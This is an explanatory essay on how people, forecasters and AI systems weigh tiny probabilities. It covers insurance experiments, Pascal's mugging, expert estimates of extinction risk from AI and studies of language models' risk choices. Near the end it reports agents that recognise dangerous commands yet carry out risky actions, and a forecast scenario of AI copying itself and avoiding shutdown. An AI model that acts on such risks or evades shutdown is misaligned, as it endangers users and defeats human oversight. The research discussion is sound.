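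These explanations predict different behaviour. People who respond to unreliability should treat a trustworthy 1% differently from a doubtful 1%, whereas people who don't register the number should treat both the same. Doubt about a reassuring estimate should also make the first group worry more. Most of the relevant experiments use chances of 1% or more, which is at least 10 million times the engineers' figure, so applying the results to much rarer events involves some guesswork.

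### Reading the odds and learning them from experience

According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight" instead of its probability. Researchers infer the weights from people's choices. When people read that something has a small chance of happening, they usually choose as if the chance were larger, rather than dismissing it.

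Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found that people who learn the odds from experience behave differently from people who read them. They tested 100 students in Israel. Half read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money. Each percentage below comes from 25 students.

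| Gamble with a rare outcome | Alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after pressing the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 points | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Winning 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Losing 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

The students who pressed the buttons chose as if the rare outcome hardly mattered, whether it was good or bad. One reason is that they typically pressed only about 15 times per choice, or roughly seven times per button. About two-thirds of those offered the 2.5% prize never saw it. Of the 19 students who saw the 10% prize less often than its odds implied, only one chose the button that offered it, compared with four of the six who saw it at least that often. Students also gave more weight to the outcomes they saw last, which were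 unlikely to include the rare one.

Someone who has never seen a rare prize has no reason to think it exists, so they aren't dismissing a small probability. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a dispute over whether such sampling errors explain the whole difference between choices based on description and choices based on experience. The largest review, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, covers more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the main cause of the difference, but some of it remained even when sampling error was almost eliminated.

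According to *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision*, people in such studies tend to overestimate how common rare events are but still give them too little weight when they choose. The remaining underweighting therefore doesn't seem to come from a belief that rare events are rarer than they are, and asking people how likely a disaster is may be a poor way to predict whether they will prepare for it.

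Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this difference could lead parents and doctors to disagree. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a routine vaccination, while a doctor remembers many children who were fine. For global catastrophes, everyone is in the doctor's position. A disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each day has about a 3-in-100,000 chance of happening during an 80-year life. If the daily chance were a thousand times higher, 97% of people would still never see it. People would feel about equally sure in either case that it wasn't going to happen, whatever the quality of the engineers' argument.

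### Paying nothing or far too much

Insurance experiments show people dismissing tiny probabilities more directly, because the participants know the odds. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest, 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents. There the bids split into two groups, as some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents. After McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40, the bids split in a similar way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds.

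The experimenters set the 1% chance of a loss themselves, so it didn't rest on a theory or model that might be wrong. Participants might have doubted that the experimenters were telling the truth, but the real chance couldn't be much below 1% and could be far above it, so doubt was a reason to buy insurance. The people who bid nothing were either not thinking about the figure's reliability or adjusting for it in the wrong direction. Their mistake cost them little, since the insurance was worth only 40 cents a round.

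Earlier laboratory studies, reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. The paper offers two explanations, one of which is that people refuse to protect themselves when the probability is below some threshold. If so, they would be discounting small probabilities out of habit, not on the basis of a theory.

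Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people may reasonably neglect a rare event because finding out its true probability takes time and effort. A householder who could gain at most $50 from choosing the right flood policy has little reason to spend a weekend studying flood maps. This can't explain the zero bids in the laboratory, where experimenters told people the probability. It also justifies less neglect as the stakes rise, so it is a weak reason to ignore a risk to billions of people.

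### The same probability with less certainty

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large sums of money and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance whether the probability was exact or vague, but fewer paid nothing when it was vague, and the rest paid more. If people dismissed small probabilities because the numbers are unreliable, a vaguer probability should have led more of them to pay nothing.

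Doubt about a reassuring estimate should move people in that direction. However, the participants largely ignored the number itself. Making the vague probability 1,000 times higher barely changed what they would pay, and how worried they were mattered much more than how likely they thought the loss was.

Experts also respond to vagueness with caution. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, ambiguity, and insurance*, asked people with economic training, including professional actuaries, to set insurance prices as buyers and as sellers. When losses were unlikely, people in both roles set higher prices if the probability was vague, and the increase was larger for sellers.

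*Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance* (Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2021) measured how much more people would pay for insurance when a risk was given as a range instead of as the range's midpoint. More than 4,000 Americans imagined owning a machine worth 100 virtual dollars (5 real ones) that would become worthless if it broke, and said how much they would pay to insure it. For a known 2% risk, they offered an average of 28 virtual dollars, although the expected loss was only 2. The same people offered 31 for a 10% risk. When told the risk was somewhere between 0 and 4% instead of exactly 2%, they offered about 3 more.

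Someone who cares only about the average risk should pay the same for "0 to 4%" as for "2%", because the chance that the risk is higher balances the chance that it is lower. Ord and colleagues recommend a correction for cases like the engineers' one in a billion, where the true risk could be much higher than the estimate but only slightly lower. The extra 3 is therefore not an example of that correction.

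A vague number is also different from one that comes from an untrustworthy source. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* (Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, 2002) reports a survey on which risks people most wanted reduced. Respondents worried more about a risk, and gave it a higher priority, when they believed experts understood it. This seems to conflict with the insurance results, where people paid more when less was known. But the participants in those experiments knew there was a real chance of loss and were unsure only of its size, while people who think experts don't understand a risk may doubt that it exists at all. If so, both results fit the formula, since doubt should raise a reassuring estimate and lower an alarming one. The survey found only a correlation, though, and worry could just as well lead people to believe that experts understand the danger.

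A more direct test would keep the stated probability at, say, one in 10,000 and vary who gives it, from a team with a long record of accurate forecasts to a stranger with none. It would also vary whether the speaker wants to calm people or alarm them. If people are allowing for argument error, they should pay more for protection when a speaker they distrust wants to calm them, and less when that speaker wants to alarm them. If people don't take in the number, the speaker's record should make no difference. Experiments with vague numbers can't separate these possibilities because they leave out the speaker's reliability and purpose.

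### Doubts about one's own reasoning

People can also doubt their own ability to use a number. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, argue that this doubt explains much of the overweighting of small probabilities. In one of their experiments, 500 people said what certain payment they would value as much as a chance of winning $15 to $25. They then said how sure they were that the right answer for them was within 50 cents of the one they had given. Enke and Graeber model the average answer as

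answer = *λ* × *a* + (1 − *λ*) × *d*

Here *a* is the answer a person would reach by reasoning perfectly, and *d* is the default they would give without thinking. The weight *λ* is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for people who are less sure of their reasoning. In choices between gambles and certain payments, the default was about 40% of the prize. In a separate experiment on estimating probabilities, it was close to 50%.

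Enke and Graeber fitted a straight line to people's answers. By that estimate, people with no doubts valued a 1% chance of a prize at about 20% of the prize on average, and people who saw a 50% chance that they were off by more than 50 cents valued it at 33%. For a 99% chance, the line gives averages of 92% for the first group and 71% for the second. But a straight line fits poorly at the ends, and the median person with no doubts gave roughly the right answer. To test whether difficulty pulls answers towards the middle, Enke and Graeber made the odds harder to read, for example by writing 10% as (7 × 6 ÷ 2 − 11)%. Doubt rose by 45%, and the answers moved further towards the middle.

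Enke and Graeber give an example from outside the laboratory. In 2011, intelligence officers told Barack Obama that the chance of Osama bin Laden being in a particular compound was between 30% and 95%. Obama replied that it was 50-50, which Enke and Graeber take to mean roughly "I don't know".

A pull towards the middle makes a tiny probability larger. Suppose someone gives 99% of the weight to the engineers' one in a billion and 1% to a default of 40%:

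(0.99 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.01 × 0.4) ≈ 0.004

People who gave a default of 40% a weight of 1% would act as if the chance were one in 250, which is 4 million times the engineers' figure. With a weight of one in a million, it would still be 400 times as high. This is the formula for argument error with the default in place of the fallback probability, so a default of 40% can't explain why people dismiss the engineers' risk. It also can't explain why they refuse the stranger, because most people would think a 0.4% chance of saving an unimaginable number of lives was well worth five dollars.

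People may have a different default for very unlikely events, perhaps zero. Enke and Graeber tested nothing below 1%, and they have no theory of where the default comes from. They raised the number of possible outcomes from two to ten, which might have lowered the default, but the results were mixed. If different people could have different defaults, the model would fit both the people who bid nothing for insurance and the people who bid too much. But that would only restate the result unless each person's default could be measured separately from their bids.

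The survey by Gandhi and colleagues partly supports this account. Some respondents could work out that a risk of 3 to 7%, with every value equally likely, averages 5%. They offered 23 to insure against a known 5% risk, while those who got the average wrong offered 34. So people who have trouble with probabilities seem to overweight small ones more. But even those who got it right offered more than four times the expected loss. Vagueness added 2.7 to offers in both groups, so confusion about arithmetic doesn't seem to be why people pay more when a probability is vague.

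Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020), in *What are we weighting for?*, suggest that overweighting tiny probabilities may not be a mistake. The experimenter knows the odds, but the participant has to allow for things the experimenter's model leaves out. Suppose a participant is told that the risk of a loss is 1%, but thinks there is a 5% chance that this figure is wrong, in which case the risk is 20%. By the formula for argument error, the participant should put the risk at 1.95%, nearly double the stated figure.

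This can justify moderate overweighting but not the offers for the imaginary machine. To justify paying 28 for a 2% risk on expected value alone, someone would need to think that the survey had a 27% chance of being wrong and that, if it was wrong, the machine was certain to break. With only $5 at stake, fear of a large loss can't explain much of the difference. Many of the high offers probably came from people who had trouble with the question.

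### Lives that will probably not be lost

Societies can also neglect small probabilities when making economic and political choices about protecting people from disasters. A 2016 paper by Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt compares two kinds of "statistical lives", meaning lives at risk when nobody knows whose they are. A road improvement might save about ten lives a year. Removing a one-in-1,000 annual chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people also saves ten lives a year on average, but in almost every year it saves nobody. Lipsitch and his co-authors argue that society usually takes more care to prevent the predictable deaths, and that there is no ethical reason for the difference.

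One cause they give is that common methods of estimating low probabilities tend to underestimate them. If a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, a 30-year record has a 97% chance of containing none. An analyst who relies on the record will conclude that the risk is zero. In the other 3% of cases, the analyst will estimate it at one in 30 or more, which is far too high. The errors balance on average, but nearly everyone who uses this method will underestimate the risk, like the students who pressed each button only seven times.

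The other cause is that people can have rational incentives to act as if a risk were smaller than it is. For example, a company with $1 billion in assets might have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. It therefore has a reason to act as if the probability were a hundredth of its real value, even if it knows the real value. In a country with a thousand such companies, there would be about one disaster a year, so a government could predict the damage even though no single company could. Lipsitch and his co-authors call the neglect a market failure, which regulation might correct.

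Both causes are unrelated to the strength of the argument for the danger, so they can lead people to neglect risks even when that argument is strong. But people who worry about a small risk can demand far too much protection, as the high bidders in the insurance experiments did.

A person who ignores anything that sounds unlikely enough will refuse the stranger and also go without flood insurance. Only the refusal fits the reasoning about argument error, and the person may have refused without considering whether the stranger's claim is reliable. Someone else may refuse because they have heard many extravagant promises and seen none kept. That experience is evidence about how far to trust the stranger, and it would not lead them to ignore a flood map.

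## Experts' estimates of extinction risk, and the dispute over what doubt implies

People who forecast human extinction rarely give figures as small as the engineers' one in a billion. In the most elaborate exercise so far, typical estimates for this century were between 1% and 6%. The case for dismissing one-in-a-billion claims doesn't apply directly to estimates that large. Doubt still matters, but these estimates have room to fall as well as rise, so it is less obvious whether doubt should raise or lower them.

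### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams and the institute, it had 169 participants, of whom 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and 80 were experts, many of them on AI, nuclear war or disease. Participants first made forecasts in private, then argued in teams for months. The organisers could not reward a correct forecast of extinction after the event, so they paid participants for explanations that their teammates found useful and for predicting one another's forecasts.

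The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it give these median estimates:

| Human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 1% | 6% |
| From AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| From nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The estimates varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI ran from 0.25% to 12%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures so low that they look like zero on the institute's graph.

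*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in months of argument. The largest shift was on AI, where the superforecasters had privately started at 0.5% and the experts at 6%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that news during the tournament might explain some of the change. He also described a typical stalemate, in which an expert would cite the estimates in Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster would answer that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

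Participants who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about germs and nuclear weapons. This suggests that many of them drew on a general sense of how fragile the world is, which works like a prior. The experts may also have been an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

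People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy reports that the best fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the total risk at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a sign that those who best understood their opponents' arguments were less worried. But people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an extreme view would score badly on this test whether or not it was right.

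The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group, 22 people who disagreed about AI, for longer discussions. It reported that the concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and still barely converged. Karger said that even the most informative short-term question they could find would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap by 2030.

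Yet both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that at least one of a broader set of disasters, including extinction, would occur within the next 1,000 years. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% depends on the danger arriving late, so it could be far too low if they are wrong about the timing.

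The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-term questions from the tournament that were settled by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred and experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This doesn't show that either group is right about extinction, since AI can improve quickly without causing extinction. But it weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk because of their forecasting record.

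The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. It also asked the panel to make many of its forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress, which should help to separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what would happen next. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel had begun updating its earlier forecasts by June 2026. These updates should make it clearer whether events change the views of people who weren't persuaded by argument.

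### How the question changes the answer

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. It then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them examples of known probabilities, such as a one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and had them fill in the missing number in "1 in X". The median fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

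The new figure for AI was 600,000 times lower than the old one, although nobody had offered a new argument about AI. The institute had added examples and asked for odds instead of percentages, so either change could explain the drop. When it repeated the survey without the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest figure still on the list. They may have been using the number to say "very unlikely". Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, may have been doing the same when she called herself an optimist and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 15%.

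One in 15 million is too low to take literally. It is below the historical rate of "planet killer" asteroid impacts alone, although searches have since lowered the estimated chance of one soon. But that doesn't make 5% right. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute notes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, which a survey about extinction has to do.

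Karger said in 2024 that nobody had tried the second format on the superforecasters or experts. One of the institute's employees expected it to affect them less than the public, because they had thought about the subject before and were more used to probabilities. But if the superforecasters' answers fell by even half as many orders of magnitude as the public's did, their 0.38% estimate for AI would become about one in 200,000.

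The institute has begun testing question formats on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning, to find out which formats distort answers least. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers. Such tests could show how much the questionnaire affects people's estimates of AI risk, though not whether those estimates are correct.

Some surveys can't record tiny probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that offered seven ranges, the lowest of which was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". Someone who thought the risk was 4% and someone who thought it was one in a billion would have ticked the same box.

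### Estimates well above one in a million

In the essay about jet engines and asteroids, Gregory Lewis proposed the one-in-a-million threshold to answer people who say that working on a one-in-1,000 risk would mean falling for Pascal's wager. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk from AI is 3,800 times that threshold. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, it is about one in 20,000 a year.

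Bringing such figures below one in a million takes a great deal of doubt. Someone who gives the experts' 3% estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and thinks there is otherwise no risk, is still left with a risk of 0.03%, or 300 in a million. To get below one in a million, they would have to give the estimate less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of being right.

The danger may be well above Lewis's threshold even if one person's effect on it is far below that threshold. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggested that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. In proportion, a $1,000 donation would have at least a one-in-100-billion chance. Lewis replies that the size of the chance depends on how people divide the effort. By his rough estimate, crossing a road once without looking carries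 an 8-in-a-million chance of injury. Doing so every day for 80 years would bring the chance to about 20%, so people should judge the habit by its total risk.

This comparison gives people a reason not to dismiss an estimate just because it is small, but it doesn't establish whether the estimate is reliable or whether they must give the experts even a 1% chance of being right.

### Whether doubt sets a minimum probability

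Yetter-Chappell and Thorstad disagreed about a 1% estimate of this kind in their exchange over the "time of perils" hypothesis. Each accused the other of handling uncertainty badly.

Yetter-Chappell objects to what he calls the "best model fallacy", which is picking the likeliest model of the future and then working out the stakes as if it were certain. He thinks Thorstad invites this mistake in his published work by arguing that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", because a hypothesis can be probably false and still account for most of the expected value. He also thinks Thorstad assumes that interstellar settlement can't happen within 2,000 years, and he can't imagine being so sure about technology even a few centuries ahead.

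Thorstad answers that readers of philosophy journals already know that uncertainty matters, and that the dispute is over the probabilities. The largest estimates of future value rely on versions of the hypothesis in which the risk of existential catastrophe is now around 10% to 20% a century, falls by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or more. Thorstad thinks such a demanding combination starts with a tiny probability, which its supporters have to raise with evidence.

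The formula for argument error shows where they part. Suppose that a sceptic's argument gives the time of perils a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and that both philosophers allow a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If the fallback probability is 1%, the result is about one in 1,000. If it is 10⁻¹⁰, the result is about 10⁻¹¹. Both calculations allow equally for error, and they differ by a factor of 100 million. (The numbers are illustrations, not either philosopher's own.)

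Someone who doubts the sceptic's argument still has to decide which probability to fall back on. Yetter-Chappell doesn't apply a 1% minimum to every hypothesis. He thinks Thorstad's "time of carols" is far less credible than the time of perils, and he says he is inclined to treat a mugger's astronomical stakes as a reason to assign a proportionately tiny probability. These are judgements about particular hypotheses, which is what Thorstad says the debate should be about.

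Thorstad's default also has a problem. A broad group of stories about the far future needn't be very improbable, even if most detailed stories are, like individual lottery tickets. "Risk is high now and later becomes very low" could come true in many ways, while the time of carols is closer to a single ticket. Commenters on Thorstad's essay added that most people don't want to die in a disaster and will keep trying to prevent one, whereas hardly anybody has a lasting wish to impose carols on everyone.

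The four claims may also support one another. If each had an independent 10% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be one in 10,000. But if the first has a 10% chance and each of the others has a 50% chance once the earlier ones are true, perhaps because whatever makes humanity much safer also tends to last, the probability is 1.25%, or 125 times as high. Someone defending a figure of about 1% would have to explain why the claims are linked, while a figure like 10⁻¹⁵ requires an explanation of why they are so unlikely to all be true even allowing for such links.

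Another commenter offered an example in Thorstad's favour. The force of gravity falls with the square of distance, so the correct exponent is 2. Suppose that some seven-year-olds guess 20 or 200. If a listener politely gives each of those guesses a weight of 3.3%, the average exponent rises to about 9. Small weights on extreme models can therefore ruin an average if nobody has checked that the models deserve them. However, we can give the children's guesses almost no weight only because we have measured gravity. Nobody has comparable measurements of the far future, so the example is a reason to distrust invented weights, including weights very close to zero.

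Extinction from AI by 2100 is a simpler hypothesis because it assumes nothing about the next million years, but Thorstad still counts it among the claims that lack enough support. A sceptic might argue that the risk is one in 10 million, with a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If we would put the risk at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is about one in 2,600. If we would put it at one in a million instead, the overall risk is about one in 5 million. The choice between 0.38% and one in a million depends partly on whether the forecasters' figures are evidence of anything.

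### Whether the figures are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use these estimates. They list three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. Two of these are counting similar past events, as car insurers do, and deriving the figure from a theory. For asteroids, scientists can do both, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, there are no similar past events to count and no adequate theory. Counting deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low figure, but, as titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that figure would describe today's systems, not the ones people fear.

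The third way is to point to a forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record of ordinary forecasts is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event. One always reports it exactly, and the other does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true chance is lower. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ for only one event in 100, and only slightly. It would take about 100 million forecasts to show which forecaster was better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

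Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that such overestimation is undetectable. The numbers are so large because nearly all the questions are about likely events. If the cautious forecaster gave 1% to each of 1,000 independent one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none would happen. If 1% were right, about ten should happen, and the chance of none happening would be only about one in 23,000. The institute could therefore catch people who inflate small risks if it asked them about enough rare events. Whether someone who is accurate about lightning is also accurate about AI is a separate problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no record settles it.

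They also object that a forecaster who allows for a mistaken model has to guess how to correct for it. This is true, and it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Yetter-Chappell argues that refusing to give any number amounts to giving the danger no weight.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus who used to work for the institute, points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. It cites the site's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators still predicted that Russia wouldn't invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The case shows that numerical forecasts can be useful for unusual events, but it is only one success, and the outcome was known within three months.

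The reply's better argument is that numbers let people say what would change their minds. In its example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in 1,000 if AI helped someone shut down the US power grid for a day, which the sceptic gives a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in 1,000 already contributes one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the sceptic's stated figure. The reply describes the increase as tenfold, so "one in 1,000" is probably a slip for one in 100,000. The slip still shows the benefit of writing numbers down, since nobody could have found the contradiction if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible" and said that such an attack would make them "more worried".

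The estimates from the institute's sceptics passed the same check. They gave a 1% chance that an independent body would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and said that if this happened they would put the risk at 1%. This scenario therefore contributes 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, which fits within their total of about 0.1%.

### Inaction or precaution

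Unreliable estimates don't by themselves favour doing nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend inaction. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. That is a sensible test for measures with other uses, such as better defences against cyberattacks, but it is too strict as a general rule. Fire insurance would fail it, because insurance isn't worth its price if the risk of fire is negligible. People buy it because they don't know that the risk is negligible.

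A better test is whether a precaution is worth its cost across the range of estimates that informed people hold. Karger similarly advises trying both groups' figures to see whether the decision changes. Suppose a measure would remove one-hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI. With 8 billion people alive, and ignoring future generations, it would save an expected 300,000 lives by the superforecasters' median estimate and 2.4 million by the experts'. If the money could otherwise have saved 1,000 lives, the measure is worthwhile by either estimate. It stops being worthwhile only if the risk is below one in 80,000. The public's estimate of one in 30 million is far below that. For cheap measures, therefore, whether the survey format inflated everyone's answers matters more than which group of forecasters is right.

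If the same measure did as much harm as a million deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines, the two medians would support opposite decisions. In that case, the unreliability that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a serious problem. They add that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They therefore set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low. But people who want to go ahead also rely on an estimate, as the physicists at Brookhaven did, and those who would bear the risk can reasonably reject that estimate too.

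Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. If so, a higher estimate of the danger would be a reason to restrict less. But a reader commenting on their essay objected that uncertainty is a problem for both sides, and asked how they could be confident about this if nobody can estimate the risk. No set of past cases shows how restricting AI affects the chance of extinction, so their claim needs the same kind of support they ask of forecasters.

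## How AI systems handle rare catastrophes, and what rule they should follow

An AI system may meet an argument about a rare catastrophe in the middle of a conversation, or produce one in its own reasoning, and respond within seconds, while a government can spend months deciding how far to trust an estimate of extinction risk. Language models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up people's instinct to refuse Pascal's mugger, which Yudkowsky feared a calculating AI would lack. They may also have picked up people's habits of ignoring small probabilities or exaggerating them.

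### Tests with gambles

The closest thing to Pascal's mugging that researchers have tried on language models is the St. Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite although people will usually pay only a small sum to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on variations of the game to see whether models that give humanlike answers reach them the way people do. When the researchers limited the number of flips or had the model play repeatedly, many models moved towards the exact mathematical answer. Changing a model's supposed wealth or occupation often had weak or inconsistent effects, although a rich person can afford a bigger bet than a poor one.

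These results are a poor guide to how the same models would respond to Bostrom's mugger. He offers a finite number of happy days, so the calculation has a definite answer, and many of the models moved towards the definite answer when there was one. A model could therefore bid modestly in the infinite game and still give the mugger the wallet.

With ordinary gambles, most models are cautious. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that when a gamble and a guaranteed payment had the same expected value, most models took the gamble between 11% and 38% of the time. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 57%. People typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, but the estimates for these models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily.

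Prospect theory was the best fit for eight of the nine models in that study, but it doesn't fit every model. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that it described larger models better than smaller ones, and that some models were more sensitive to losses and others to gains. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), the choices of a small Google model, Gemma-2-9B, matched neither prospect theory nor expected utility. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) compared decisions described in words with the same decisions stated only in mathematics. It found that the description of the scenario affected what models chose, which would help a mugger because the mugger writes the description.

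I found no published test of language models on Pascal's mugging itself, or of whether they discount an estimate because the argument behind it may be wrong. The experiment suggested earlier for people, which varies the speaker's record and purpose while keeping the stated probability fixed, would be cheap to run on models.

### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) checked models' forecasts of 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport, and found that all the selected models were better calibrated than a betting-market baseline. *CHAIN* (2026) describes overconfidence in models' probabilities as persistent and widespread, and says it varies with the subject and the type of question. These findings are compatible because a model can be better calibrated than the market and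 still be overconfident.

Neither result shows how models handle very small probabilities. Mistakes in that range barely change overall calibration scores. If a model gives a 0.1% chance to events that happen 1% of the time, it is wrong by less than one percentage point but understates the risk tenfold. There are also too few events to test such small estimates. Even if a model had given each of the 1,367 events a one-in-a-million chance and none had happened, that wouldn't confirm its estimates, because a true rate of one in 450 would produce the same result about 5% of the time.

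Weather forecasters have a similar problem. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) showed that leading statistical models gave miscalibrated forecasts of extreme wind speeds. Training the models with a different loss function improved those forecasts but made forecasts of common wind speeds less well calibrated. Language models are very different, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model that forecasts football matches well will also forecast disasters well.

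### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

An AI agent may correctly identify a danger when asked about it and still take the dangerous action. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and Li (2025) asked agents direct questions, such as whether a command that deletes everything on a computer is dangerous. The agents answered more than 98% of the questions correctly. Their performance dropped by more than 23% when they had to spot the risks in a record of actions. When they carried out tasks themselves, they passed fewer than 26% of the safety tests. A separate checker that turned each proposed action into a general description before judging it cut risky actions by 55%.

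Those agents are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the gap is a reason for caution about every result from hypothetical gambles. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds that severe behaviour may appear only in a few unusual situations. To report its behaviour accurately, a model would have to imagine those situations and predict what it would do, which is hardest for the rarest ones.

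### What developers tell their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to give the highest priority to being "broadly safe", which mainly means not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. Claude is meant to keep to this priority when someone tries to convince it that harmful behaviour is justified, and "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues explain that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values or mistaken views without anyone having noticed, and any of its conclusions could therefore rest on a faulty argument.

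Holden Karnofsky, a contributor to Claude's constitution, argued in 2011 that a bigger claim with no more evidence deserves less weight. The constitution contains no such formula, and no probability below which Claude may ignore a harm. Claude is supposed to weigh how likely a harm is, along with how severe, widespread and reversible it would be.

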